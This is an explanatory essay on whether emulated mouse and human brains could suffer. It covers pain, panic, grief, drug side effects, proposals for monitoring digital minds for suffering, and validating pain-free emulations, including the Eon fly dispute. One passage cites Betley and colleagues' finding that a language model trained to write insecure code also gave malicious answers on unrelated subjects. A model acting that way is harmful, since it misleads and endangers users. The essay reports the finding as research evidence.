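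Nausea can start with a toxin in the blood, an irritated gut or a mismatch between what the eyes and the inner ear detect. The mismatch is a particular risk for an emulation in a virtual world, which might feel sick if the picture lags behind its head movements, as people do in a poor virtual-reality headset. Thirst begins mainly in a few small areas near the front of the hypothalamus that respond when the blood becomes too salty. Modelers could prevent thirst by keeping the simulated blood at a healthy concentration, but they could not then study drinking.

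Painkillers don't offer a general solution. Morphine can relieve breathlessness, but it often causes nausea.

### Panic in people without an amygdala

A woman known as SM lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. Snakes, spiders, horror films and a robbery at knifepoint did not frighten her. Modelers who knew only this might silence an emulation's amygdala and assume that the emulation could no longer feel fear.

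In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked SM, who had not felt fear since childhood, and two other women with the same disease to take one deep breath of 35% carbon dioxide. Earlier work in mice had shown that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear, so the researchers expected the women to stay calm, but all three panicked. They gasped, tried to tear off their masks and said afterward that they had been afraid of suffocating and dying, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*.

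University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013) reports that only three of 12 healthy participants panicked, while all three patients with amygdala damage did. Before the test, many of the healthy participants had begun to sweat and their hearts had sped up, but the patients had shown no fear. The researchers suggested that an intact amygdala may normally restrain panic. That is possible, but three patients is a very small sample. If the damage made no difference, all three patients would still be among the six people out of 15 who panicked about 4% of the time.

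Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016), in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, then tested two of the women, identical twins, with a drug similar to adrenaline. It speeds up the heart and makes people feel breathless without raising their carbon dioxide. Both twins became anxious. One panicked and rated her breathlessness 10 out of 10. The other did not panic and felt no breathlessness, although all 15 healthy participants felt some. Four of those 15 also panicked, so the study doesn't support the idea that amygdala damage makes panic much more likely.

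The twins have the same genes and nearly the same damage, yet they reacted differently, so a modeler cannot predict what an emulation will feel just from knowing which region is silenced. The second twin's reaction also suggests that blocking the sense of breathlessness might prevent some panic, though one person's reaction is weak evidence.

Researchers don't yet know which other regions produce the fear. The University of Iowa mentions the brainstem, the insula and the diencephalon, which includes the thalamus and hypothalamus. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* cites a proposed network of the locus coeruleus, the hypothalamus, part of the midbrain and the amygdala. The Scientist's *A Novel Panic Pathway in the Brain* cites a 2024 mouse study that traced panic-like behavior to a pathway within the brainstem. Until they know more, controlling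 the simulated blood and lungs is a safer way to prevent this kind of panic than silencing any one region.

### Loss and low mood

No virtual body can prevent grief. If the emulated cook wakes to find that the original cook is still living at home with the family, the emulated cook may grieve for the family even with no signals from below the neck. Mice are social animals, so an emulated mouse that is run alone may miss the company of other mice.

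Edits aimed at pain would probably leave the distress of rejection or separation in place. Wager's neurologic pain signature distinguishes bodily pain from social rejection, so the two seem to involve different patterns of brain activity. Opioids affect more than bodily pain, since small doses of morphine also reduce the distress calls of young animals taken from their mothers.

Low mood is harder still to prevent, because it may have no trigger that modelers could withhold. If the original brain was depressed when researchers scanned it, the emulation may begin depressed. Errors in the simulated neuromodulators might also depress an emulation of a cheerful person. An emulated person could report feeling depressed, but in an emulated mouse researchers would have to look for indirect signs, such as a loss of interest in sweet food.

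### Brain states that nobody has seen before

All of these states have counterparts in living people or animals. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, by the philosophers Adam Bradley and Bradford Saad, describes an imaginary emulation named Emma who also enters states with no such counterparts.

Emma begins as an average of thousands of scanned brains, and such an average may work like none of them. Suppose that in one donor, neuron A raises neuron C's voltage by 8 mV and neuron B has no effect, while in another donor the reverse is true. In the average, A and B each raise C's voltage by 4 mV. If C's threshold is 7 mV above rest, C fires in the average only when A and B fire together, whereas in each donor one of them is enough.

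Emma's early activity is so disordered that Bradley and Saad doubt she has beliefs or desires. Later she resembles a person who is dreaming or psychotic, and she thinks coherently only after the equivalent of millions of years of processing. Before then, she might suffer from confusion or undergo what they call "alien harms", which humans cannot experience or even imagine. Researchers learned the neural signs of suffering from people who could report it and from animals that behaved as if in distress. If Emma's brain works differently, the absence of those signs is weak evidence that she isn't suffering.

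Sandberg would worry less when an emulation's activity is unlike the real animal's. That is reasonable if the activity resembles random noise. It is less convincing for Emma's middle stage, when her brain may be orderly enough to have experiences but too strange for anyone to interpret.

The argument is weaker for a mouse emulation copied from one brain, because such an emulation starts much closer to a working animal. It still applies to the first versions, which will probably contain serious errors. Researchers could pause an emulation whenever its activity left the range recorded in healthy animals. This would limit its time in unfamiliar states, though an early version might be outside that range almost constantly.

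### Monitoring an emulation and keeping it from suffering

In 2022 the same two philosophers proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent. Researchers would create an advanced digital mind only if they could know roughly what it felt, monitor it for signs of suffering, and keep it out of the states that produce those signs.

The first step relies on a thought experiment from the philosopher David Chalmers, in which a person's neurons are replaced, a few at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. If the person had a headache that vanished at some point in the series, switching the critical chips in and out would make it come and go. But the brain would work the same way throughout, so the person would keep insisting that nothing had changed. Saad and Bradley find it implausible that a rational person could fail to notice this, and conclude that the final, digital brain would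 feel much as the original did, if it felt anything.

A critic can reply that the person's failure to notice is unsurprising. The chips preserve everything that leads to a report, so the person would report the same thing even if the feeling changed. Supporters of integrated information theory have a reason to give this reply, because they already doubt that software can feel much.

Even if the argument works, it applies only to digital minds that such a series could connect to a normally functioning human. This limit is awkward for the methods of preventing pain.

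| Method | Closest living comparison | Allowed by the strict proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold nociceptive signals | A healthy person whom nothing is hurting | Yes |
| Silence a pain pathway in the brain | At best, a patient with similar damage | No |
| Simulate an analgesic | A person on morphine | Only under a looser rule |
| Simulate an anesthetic | An anesthetized patient, who cannot report anything | Doubtful even then |

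Saad and Bradley rule out removing a "pain center" because the resulting brain would no longer work like a normal person's. The edit might reduce suffering, but it would also remove the basis for knowing what the emulation felt. They suggest researchers could loosen this requirement to allow comparisons with people on painkillers, people with pain asymbolia and people born unable to feel pain, since they can all describe what they feel.

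The proposal would require a very accurate emulation and a way to prove its accuracy before running it. Emma's early versions would fail, so researchers could not develop her by trial and error. They would also need a complete list of the signs of suffering in the brain, and no such list exists. The difficulty is greater for a mouse because nobody knows exactly what a living mouse feels, even if the thought experiment might show that an emulated mouse feels the same.

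A monitor that detects suffering can stop it only after it has begun. Running a copy of the emulation a minute ahead to check for suffering would expose the copy to that suffering. To prevent suffering entirely, researchers would have to predict it from milder warning signs and accept that they would often pause the emulation unnecessarily.

### Removing all negative feelings

Since suffering has so many sources, modelers might try to remove the capacity for it altogether, but silencing one region would not be enough. Roger still felt pain, and SM still felt panic, after losing brain regions that researchers often link to such feelings. The edit would have to cover the parabrachial nucleus, the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal gray and much of the cortex, as well as the neuromodulators that affect mood.

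It might even have to reach the systems that handle reward. A common model of learning from rewards is:

new expectation = old expectation + rate × (reward − old expectation)

Suppose an emulated mouse expects 5 drops of sugar water but gets 3, and its learning rate is 0.5. The difference is −2, so its expectation falls by half of that, to 4. Neurons that release dopamine fire less when a reward falls short, and that drop in firing may be part of what disappointment feels like. If modelers deleted every negative difference, the mouse would keep expecting 5 drops however often it got 3.

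Saad and Bradley suggest a gentler alternative, shifting the whole scale of feeling upward. Suppose feelings run from −10 to 10, a burn is −9 and a warm bath is 6. Adding 11 to everything makes the burn 2 and the bath 17. The emulation would still prefer the bath by the same margin, but nothing would feel bad. But nobody knows how a brain represents zero, the point where unpleasant turns into pleasant. And if a feeling is bad because it is worse than the alternatives, the burn would still feel bad after the shift.

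An emulation with no negative feelings might not be the same kind of subject. Partial cases suggest a person can lose a lot of negative feeling and remain recognizably a person. Jo Cameron reports very little pain, anxiety or fear, and the patient SM lived for decades without fear of external threats. But both still have some unpleasant feelings. Someone who could not feel grief, guilt or worry might remember loving a child and be untroubled by the child's death. Many people would say that this was no longer love, and that the edit had replaced the person instead of protecting them.

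For a mouse, whose attachments and plans are presumably simpler, the loss seems less serious. After the edit, neither the emulated mouse nor the emulated person would have a living counterpart. Researchers applying Sandberg's principle of analogy would then have nothing to compare the emulation with, and the thought experiment about replacing neurons would not apply. They would have to use the same incomplete list of signs that made the edit attractive to infer that the emulation was free of suffering.

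Feeling no distress also doesn't guarantee good treatment. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* discusses Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft designed to dive into the Sun and be overjoyed about it. If its mission were trivial, creating it could be wrong even though it never suffered. An emulated person who could not mind confinement would never complain about it, so modelers would lose one of the main ways to learn they were doing something wrong. A person could at least decide before the scan whether to accept such an edit.

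## What else changes when pain is blocked?

Blocking pain can change how an emulation learns, how much it cares about others and how its neurons respond to stimuli. These effects depend largely on the method and on how long the block lasts. An emulated mouse that loses its nociceptive signals for an hour while researchers study its vision would hardly change, but one that had never felt pain might not learn what to avoid.

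### The objection that removing pain impairs the mind

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad consider building their imaginary emulation, Emma, with her pain center disabled from the start. They accept that she might suffer less, but think the edit would probably harm her by impairing her ability to function. It would also harm other people, who would lose the benefits of a more capable emulation.

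They support this with two comparisons. It is hard to stop a person from ever entering one psychological state without affecting the rest of their psychology, and it is hard to change a language model's behavior in only one narrow domain. For the second, they cite Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects.

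The two comparisons are evidence that side effects are likely, but neither is about pain, and they are little help in judging how serious the side effects would be. A modest impairment might be worth accepting. People with chronic pain often take drugs that make them drowsy and feel better off for it.

### What pain teaches

The objection is strongest for learning. The rule that described an emulated mouse's disappointment over sugar water can also describe how it learns to avoid a burn:

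new expected pain = old expected pain + rate × (pain felt − old expected pain)

Suppose a mouse finds food on a hot plate and will put up with 5 units of pain to get it. The plate causes 8 units, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Visits to the plate | Expected pain, no drug | Expected pain, drug that halves pain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | Stays away | 3.5 |

Without the drug, the mouse stays away after two burns. With it, the expected pain rises toward 4 but never reaches the 5 needed to keep the mouse away, so the mouse keeps going back and getting burned. A drug that removes only half the pain could therefore prevent this kind of learning completely.

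When Kang's team silenced thalamic CGRP neurons in mice, the mice also reacted to painful heat without learning from it. A painless warning, like the tingling that one man without Nav1.7 felt, might teach the same lesson, but nobody knows whether a warning strong enough to teach a newborn mouse could avoid being at all unpleasant.

Pain also affects attention, posture and rest. A cook with a burned palm finds it hard to follow a recipe, and someone with a sprained ankle limps and sits down more. People born without pain make fewer of these adjustments, which helps explain their joint damage. Modelers can repair an emulated mouse's virtual leg, but they couldn't use the mouse to study limping if blocking its pain made it walk normally on a broken leg.

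Some injuries heal better with use than with rest. Rats with good pain relief use an injured limb more, and the mechanical load helps the bone heal.

### Molecules that serve both learning and pain

An edit aimed at pain could also affect learning unrelated to injury, because pain and learning depend on some of the same molecules. NMDA receptors, which ketamine blocks, help synapses strengthen with use. Some of these receptors contain a subunit called NR2B. In 1999, Tang and colleagues engineered mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain, and the mice learned and remembered better than ordinary ones.

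Wei, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, examined how mice with extra NR2B in the forebrain respond to injury. The extra NR2B strengthened NMDA receptor responses in the anterior cingulate cortex and insula, but not in the spinal cord. The altered mice reacted like ordinary mice in tests of brief pain, but more strongly after injections that cause inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* adds that they were still unusually sensitive to touch three days after being injected with one of the irritants.

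In ordinary animals, inflammation increases the amount of NR2B in the cingulate cortex, and drugs that block NR2B there reduce the animals' sensitivity to pain. A modeler who weakened NR2B throughout the forebrain to prevent lasting pain might also weaken the emulation's memory. According to *Plasticity of NMDA receptor NR2B subunit in memory and chronic pain*, learning, unlike inflammation, does not increase NR2B, so a modeler might be able to avoid weakening memory by blocking only the increase. This edit would not help an emulation whose synapses have fixed strengths, because such an emulation can neither learn this way nor develop this kind of lasting pain.

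Other molecules also link memory and pain, but not always in the same direction. Mice without the enzyme AC1 react less to formalin. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* reports that mice with extra AC1 recognize objects better but take longer to lose a fear once the danger has passed. The protein CREB helps cells form lasting memories. In *Genetic enhancement of neuropathic and inflammatory pain*, mice with extra CREB in the forebrain licked a formalin-injected paw for 288 seconds in the second phase of the test, compared with 454 for ordinary mice. Yet extra CREB made other kinds of lasting pain worse.

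*The Mousing Problem* (2026) uses the Doogie mouse and two other altered strains to argue that how a brain becomes intelligent determines how it suffers. Three strains are far too few to establish that, but they are reason enough to check an emulation's memory after editing its pain, and to check whether its pain has changed after improving its memory.

### Opioids, reward and other people

Opioids are rewarding as well as analgesic, partly because they quiet neurons that normally inhibit dopamine-releasing neurons. An emulated mouse might therefore return to the place where it received a simulated opioid even if nothing hurt. Grey Matters Journal's *Pain and distress in animal research* describes injured mice that spent more time in the part of a cage associated with morphine before they showed any signs of distress. This preference can reveal hidden pain, but only if it is stronger than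 in healthy mice given the same drug.

The side effects also differ between species. Buprenorphine, a common laboratory opioid, makes mice so active that their daytime and nighttime activity differ less, but it sedates rats. Some rats also eat their bedding, apparently because they feel sick. Using data from rats to simulate the drug in a mouse would therefore produce the wrong behavior.

*A pill as a quick solution* links regular opioid use in people to less concern for others and more difficulty recognizing their emotions. The drugs may not be the cause, because people who take opioids regularly often have chronic pain or an addiction, and either could have the same effect.

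Researchers can test paracetamol (acetaminophen) more rigorously by randomly assigning healthy people to take it. *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes an experiment in which students took either 1,000 milligrams or a placebo and then heard blasts of noise. Those on paracetamol found the noise less unpleasant, thought it would bother another participant less, and felt less concern for that person. HCPLive's *Acetaminophen makes people a little bit heartless* describes another test, in which students watched two players exclude a third from an online game. Those on paracetamol rated the third player's hurt feelings as less severe.

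Members of the same group then tested empathy for happy people in *A Social Analgesic?* (Mischkowski, Crocker and Way, 2019). They gave 114 people paracetamol or a placebo and asked them to read pleasant scenarios. Readers who took paracetamol felt less pleasure and empathy, but still recognized that the people in the scenarios were enjoying themselves.

Other laboratories' results are less consistent. Garrison, McDonald and colleagues found in *Electrocortical Effects of Acetaminophen during Emotional Picture Viewing* that paracetamol did not change the brain's electrical responses to emotional pictures or negative feedback. *Social pain*, a 2025 review, states that every paracetamol study it included found less pain from rejection. One of these was *Acetaminophen does not affect cardiac and brain responses*, a study of 72 students in which paracetamol did not weaken heart or brain responses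 to rejection. The review counted it because of an unexpected change in behavior. Students on a placebo gradually learned to predict fewer acceptances, while those on paracetamol stayed as optimistic as before.

That last result may matter more for emulations than the ones on empathy, because it suggests that a mild painkiller can interfere with learning from bad experiences that don't involve injury. But the researchers had not predicted it, so it needs to be replicated.

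Avoiding a drug's side effects might not be enough to preserve an emulation's concern for others. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022), 45 people felt less pain after taking a fake painkiller. They also made less physical effort than a control group to spare somebody else pain, and chose to help less often when only the lowest level of help was on offer. They had taken no active drug, so the relief itself, or the belief in it, must have made the difference. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021), did not find the drop in empathy that would occur if people used their own bodily sensations to share somebody else's pain. A precisely edited emulation might therefore become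 a little less helpful, but would probably still understand that other people suffer.

### Painkillers in animal laboratories

NIH's *Guideline for Pain and Distress in Laboratory Animals* (2026) already tells animal researchers to minimize pain "without compromising study objectives". In Canadian interviews reported in *Pain Management for Animals Used in Science*, more than half of the scientists, but none of the veterinarians, worried that analgesics might interfere with experiments. One scientist knew that the animal would wake with "a huge headache" but delayed the analgesic for fear of extra bleeding.

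Painkillers often affect more than pain. Morphine and fentanyl suppress the immune system, and fentanyl given before an induced heart attack reduces the damage to a rodent's heart. Drugs like ibuprofen can prevent mice from ovulating and may slow bone healing. *Increased incidence of weight-loss-associated humane endpoints in rats* reports that, after a brain injury, more rats on slow-release buprenorphine reached the weight-loss limit set to prevent suffering.

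But untreated pain distorts results too. It raises stress hormones, lowers insulin and testosterone, and weakens parts of the immune system. Rodents in pain eat, sleep and burrow less. *Reporting animal research*, which explains a widely used set of reporting guidelines, warns that both pain and its treatment can make data more variable, and asks researchers to describe the drugs they gave, but many don't. *Refinement of the motorised laminectomy-assisted rat spinal cord injury model* cites a review of experiments that opened the skulls of rats and mice, in which 87.8% of reports from 2009 and 74.8% from 2019 failed to mention anesthesia and analgesia.

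*Applying refinement to the use of mice and rats*, a paper on arthritis research, recommends giving the animals painkillers unless there is a sound scientific reason not to. It points out that trials in people rarely exclude painkillers, so an animal on painkillers may resemble a patient more closely than one left in pain.

Emulations would make it easier to separate a drug's effects from those of pain, because researchers could start every run from the same saved mouse emulation. The table shows invented times for finding food in a maze.

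| | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 10 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Injury | 20 seconds | 13 seconds |

The drug alone slows the mouse by 2 seconds. Once the mouse is on the drug, the injury adds only 1 second. If the drug removes all the pain and the effects simply add up, pain explains 9 of the 10 seconds that the untreated injury adds. That calculation requires a run with an untreated injury, which could hurt the emulation. Researchers who want to know only the drug's side effects can compare the two uninjured runs, neither of which needs to cause pain.

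### Breeding rodents that suffer less

Reducing an animal's pain for life raises different problems from giving it a drug before surgery. *Raising Welfare for Lab Rodents* (Balwit, 2024) describes "compassionate breeding", a proposal by Jacob Shwartz-Lucas of the Animal Pain Research Institute to breed from the animals that cope best with pain. The aim is to reduce extreme and pathological pain while leaving enough pain to protect the animal.

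The laboratory of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has tried to reach a similar goal by editing genes. It first disabled the gene for Nav1.7 in mice, but the mice could not respond adequately to harm from their surroundings or each other. It has since turned to FAAH, the gene next to Jo Cameron's unusual deletion, because mice without FAAH keep enough pain signaling to avoid damage. These results support Bradley and Saad's objection to removing all pain, but not an objection to reducing it.

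Some animal welfare experts worry that dulling animals' pain would stop them from behaving as their species normally does. In a comment published by Asimov Press, a researcher who builds monitoring systems for laboratory mice objected that academics don't want animals whose behavior is altered from the start. Balwit replied that the goal is to reduce pain to a level suited to the laboratory.

However, scientists already accept some unusual animals. According to Balwit, about five-sixths of laboratory mice belong to one inbred strain that is prone to heart disease and hearing loss. Researchers tolerate these defects because they know them well and can compare their results with decades of earlier work. A strain that feels less pain would at first lack that record of earlier work, as would an edited emulation.

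### What anesthesia does to recordings

General anesthesia distorts results much more than most analgesics do, even in parts of the brain with no special role in pain. Haider, Häusser and Carandini (2013), in *Inhibition dominates sensory responses in the awake cortex*, recorded from the visual cortex of mice while they were awake and while they were anesthetized. Under anesthesia, the cortex responded to stimuli across a larger part of the visual field, and its responses lasted much longer.

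Recordings from inside individual neurons suggested why. In awake mice, inhibition was much stronger than excitation and came from a very wide area, so it shortened the responses and kept them from spreading. Under anesthesia, inhibition only equaled excitation, perhaps because the neurons that provide it fire less.

Inhibition can also work differently in anesthetized and awake brains. In *Active cortical networks promote shunting fast synaptic inhibition in vivo*, Burman, Brodersen and colleagues (2023) found that GABA-A receptors lower a neuron's voltage in anesthetized mice. In awake mice, the receptors mostly hold the voltage near where it already is, which makes other inputs less effective. This effect is called shunting. The difference depends on E, the voltage the inhibitory synapse pulls the cell toward. If several currents act on a neuron for long enough, its voltage settles at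 an average of the voltages they pull toward, weighted by their conductances.

Suppose the leak has a conductance of 10 nS and pulls toward −65 mV, excitation has 5 nS and pulls toward 0 mV, and inhibition has 10 nS.

| Active inputs | Voltage if E is −80 mV | Voltage if E is −65 mV |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition only | −72.5 mV | −65 mV |
| Excitation only | −43 mV | −43 mV |
| Both | −58 mV | −52 mV |

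When E is −65 mV, inhibition has no visible effect on a resting neuron, but it still cancels part of the excitation. Many models, including the one by Sacha and colleagues, fix E at a value such as −80 mV. If modelers took that value from anesthetized animals, their awake emulation would have the wrong kind of inhibition even without a simulated drug.

Anesthesia reverses some visual responses but not others, so no single correction would turn anesthetized recordings into awake ones. *Stimulus relevance modulates contrast adaptation in visual cortex* found that moving stripes suppressed many neurons in awake mice but excited the same neurons under anesthesia. Some visual neurons respond less when a mouse's two eyes see conflicting images, and *Continuous flash suppression responses in mouse visual cortex* still found this reduction in anesthetized mice.

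If researchers anesthetized an emulated mouse to protect it during a study of vision, they would be studying vision under anesthesia. Keeping the mouse awake with its nociceptors silent would be better for the research, and it wouldn't harm the mouse as long as its surroundings were pleasant.

### Short blocks, long blocks and experiments that need pain

The length of the block matters because memories of pain can protect an emulation for a while. The mouse that has learned to expect 6 units of pain from the hot plate will stay away even after researchers block its pain. But if it touches the plate by accident and feels nothing, its expected pain falls to 3, and it goes back for the food. This may never happen during an hour-long block, but over months an emulation could lose many of its useful fears unless researchers regularly restored a saved copy. Bradley and Saad's objection applies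 most fully to an emulation that had never felt pain, because it would have no such fears.

The type of experiment matters at least as much:

| Experiment on an emulated mouse | Likely effect of blocking pain |
|---|---|
| Mapping responses in the visual cortex | Almost none, if the mouse is awake |
| Learning a maze to find food | Small, unless the method also affects memory or reward |
| Learning that a tone predicts a shock | Prevents most of the learning |
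| Walking on a broken leg | Removes the limp and the rest |
| Testing a painkiller | Removes what researchers want to measure |

In the first two cases, modelers can withhold nociceptive signals. Replacing the shock with the smell of a predator would preserve the learning but replace pain with fear. Researchers could test some painkillers without simulating a whole mouse. A drug that blocks Nav1.8, for example, acts on nociceptors, so they could simulate those neurons and part of the spinal cord and leave out the brain. A drug meant to make pain less unpleasant has to be tested in a brain that can find pain unpleasant, so any edit that removed this capacity would make the test impossible.

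## Can a brain modified to be free of pain still be validated as a faithful copy?

Researchers could validate a pain-free emulation for work unrelated to pain, such as a study of vision. But a faithful copy would respond to injury as the original brain did, so they could not fully validate the emulation as a copy. To check that its pain circuits were accurate, they would have to run those circuits without the modification, which might cause the emulation pain.

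### A match, not a high score

Validation means testing whether an emulation is accurate enough for its intended use. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes two batteries of tests to measure an emulated person's fidelity to the person whose brain researchers scanned. One battery tests the activity of the network, and the other tests behavior. Both authors work at the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation.

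The network battery measures how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between their spikes are, how closely the firing of different neurons is correlated and how the network responds to stimuli. A model can get one of these right and another wrong. For example, two neurons that each fire ten times a second might take turns in the original but always fire together in the emulation, even though their average rates match. Simulating in time steps that are too long can cause this kind of error by artificially synchronizing neurons.

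Researchers can't expect individual spikes to match. Activity in neural networks is often chaotic, so tiny differences grow quickly, and even the same model can produce different spike times on different software. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* explains that modelers therefore compare statistics such as average firing rates. Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, recommend also checking different implementations of a model against each other, which catches some programming mistakes. But Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) warn in *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* that implementations using the same incorrect methods will reproduce the same incorrect result.

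To test behavior, Linssen and Koene draw on standard psychological tests of memory, planning, language and movement. In one, a person watches a series of letters and responds when a letter matches the one shown, say, two letters earlier. They also suggest asking about personal memories. A mouse could take few of these tests, though it could run a maze.

Both batteries are meant to measure how well the emulation matches the original. If the original person scored 60% on the letter test, an emulation that scores 58% is a better copy than one that scores 95%. Linssen and Koene point out that an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By the same standard, an emulation of someone with migraines should have migraines, and an emulated mouse should lick a burned paw for as long as the original would. Preventing the pain may be kinder, but it makes the copy less faithful.

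Linssen and Koene think even a thorough battery of tests would be necessary but not sufficient for validation. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to include or how close the match must be, and they generally can't tell what a pattern of spikes means. Waking up as an emulation may also change a person's needs and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing people immediately afterward. Early testing would also help with a pain-free emulation, because the person would have had little time to adjust to life without pain.

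### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues set five minimum requirements for a model to count as an emulation. It must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different cell types, represent each neuron at least as a single point, and run at the timescale of spikes.

What counts as "nearly all" the neurons is open to argument. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web edition of their full report, requires a whole-brain model to have at least 95% of them, while the full report requires 90%. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues has about 91% of the neurons in the fly's wiring map, so it meets only the full report's threshold.

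A pain-free emulation could easily meet this minimum. Under the 95% rule, an emulated mouse could lack 3.5 million neurons, so a modeler could delete the whole parabrachial nucleus, a possible bottleneck for pain in mice, and still have enough. The minimum also doesn't require changeable synapses or neuromodulation.

Zanichelli and colleagues want to measure fidelity itself by testing behavior in a simulated body and responses to controlled disturbances. Few models have been tested this way. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 prominent simulations and finds strong modeling of connections but limited validation of behavior. In December 2025, the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* stated that nobody had a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

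### The Eon fly

Three months later, Eon Systems released a video of its virtual fly, which walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then eats. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, by the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), calls it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" but doesn't explain how the company measured this accuracy. The same percentage of Shiu's predictions proved correct in live flies, but those predictions came from the brain model without a body.

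Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared two days later and makes more modest claims. Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes events in the virtual world to sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model, runs the model, and reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two types of neuron steer the fly, one sets its forward speed, and the motor neuron MN9 makes it feed. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Eon's engineers set by hand how strongly the selected neurons affect movement, and controllers trained to imitate real flies then move the legs. The company compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, and describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration.

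Critics objected that the body model supplied the walking and grooming. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that such a body can turn even badly timed signals into normal steps. Preserving Hope suggests that a three-line script could replace the brain model and produce much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward.

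In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem by giving a virtual fly a worm's brain. They randomly connected readings from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the walking can't be evidence that the model works like either animal's brain.

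The sphinx is not an exact replica of Eon's fly, which used a fly's wiring and hand-chosen links. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would have produced equally good walking, but they didn't test one, and a reviewer asked them to. Their main point still holds, because they needed only one example of realistic behavior from the wrong brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

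Another reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that the model was meaningless if they had put a fly's brain in it. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes checking the copy's neural activity. Real flies have a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing, and a faithful copy should have the same activity, even when the fly is doing nothing. Koene and Shiu both have a stake in this dispute. Koene works for the foundation, which is developing its own validation tests, while Shiu helped write the minimum requirements and owns shares in Eon.

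If a modeler silenced every neuron in Eon's fly that carries nociceptive signals, the fly would probably behave the same way in the video, because nothing in the video hurts it. A test that gives the same result with and without the edit can't show that the edited fly is a good copy or that the edit worked.

### How an edit can hide an error

Suppose the original mouse licked its paws after eight seconds on a hot plate, and the emulated mouse doesn't react within 30 seconds. If modelers silenced some of its pain neurons, they hoped for this result. But the emulation would also fail to react if the tracing software had missed thousands of connections in its spinal cord. Both the edit and the error make the emulation differ from the original, and if the edit removes the whole response, modelers can't detect the error with this test.

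Modelers could leave the pain tests out of the validation battery, but they would then know least about the circuits they had edited. For example, they could miss a software tracing error that lets nociceptive signals bypass the silenced neurons and reach the cortex. Deciding which tests to leave out is also hard, because many neurons involved in pain also respond to other threats.

The conflict is mildest if modelers only withhold nociceptive signals, because researchers can then compare the emulation with a healthy, unhurt animal. Most of Linssen and Koene's tests already fit this comparison, since testing memory, for example, doesn't involve hurting the subject.

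But these tests reveal nothing about how the emulation would respond to an injury. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain why with a model that, leaving out random noise, has this form:

dx/dt = f(x) + b × u

Here x is the state of the system, f(x) is how it changes when left alone, u is an input from outside, and b is how sensitive the system is to that input. When u is zero, b has no effect. The paper is about predicting the effects of brain stimulation, but u could also be the signal from a burn. Two emulated mice that differed only in b, with values of 1 and 3, would behave identically while their nociceptors were silent. If a software fault then let through a signal of 2, it would push the first mouse's state by 2 and the second's by 6. An emulation that had passed every painless test could therefore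 be much more sensitive to injury than the original mouse.

### Comparing a drugged emulation with a drugged animal

If modelers remove pain by changing the brain model itself, the best way to validate the emulation is to change the animal in the same way. Researchers could compare an emulation on simulated morphine with a mouse on real morphine, or silence neurons in the emulation and compare it with a mouse whose corresponding neurons have been silenced with light. The emulation would then have to match the animal's pain relief too. Because mapping destroys the brain, researchers would have to record the original mouse with and without the drug beforehand, or rely on other mice.

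Comparing a drugged emulation with a drugged mouse is a fair test of the drugged emulation, but a weaker test of the undrugged one. As a made-up example, suppose some brainstem neurons fire ten times a second (10 Hz) when a mouse steps on a hot plate, and morphine reduces this to 7 Hz. The same neurons in the drugged emulation also fire at 7 Hz.

| | Without the drug | Effect of the drug | With the drug |
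|---|---|---|---|
| Living mouse | 10 Hz | −3 Hz | 7 Hz |
| Accurate emulation | 10 Hz | −3 Hz | 7 Hz |
| Inaccurate emulation | 13 Hz | −6 Hz | 7 Hz |

The undrugged emulation would fire at 10 Hz only if the simulated drug had the same effect as the real one. An emulation that would fire at 13 Hz without the drug passes the same test if the simulated drug is twice as strong as the real one, because one measurement can't determine both the undrugged firing rate and the drug's strength. Once the simulated drug wore off, that emulation would respond to the hot plate more strongly than any mouse.

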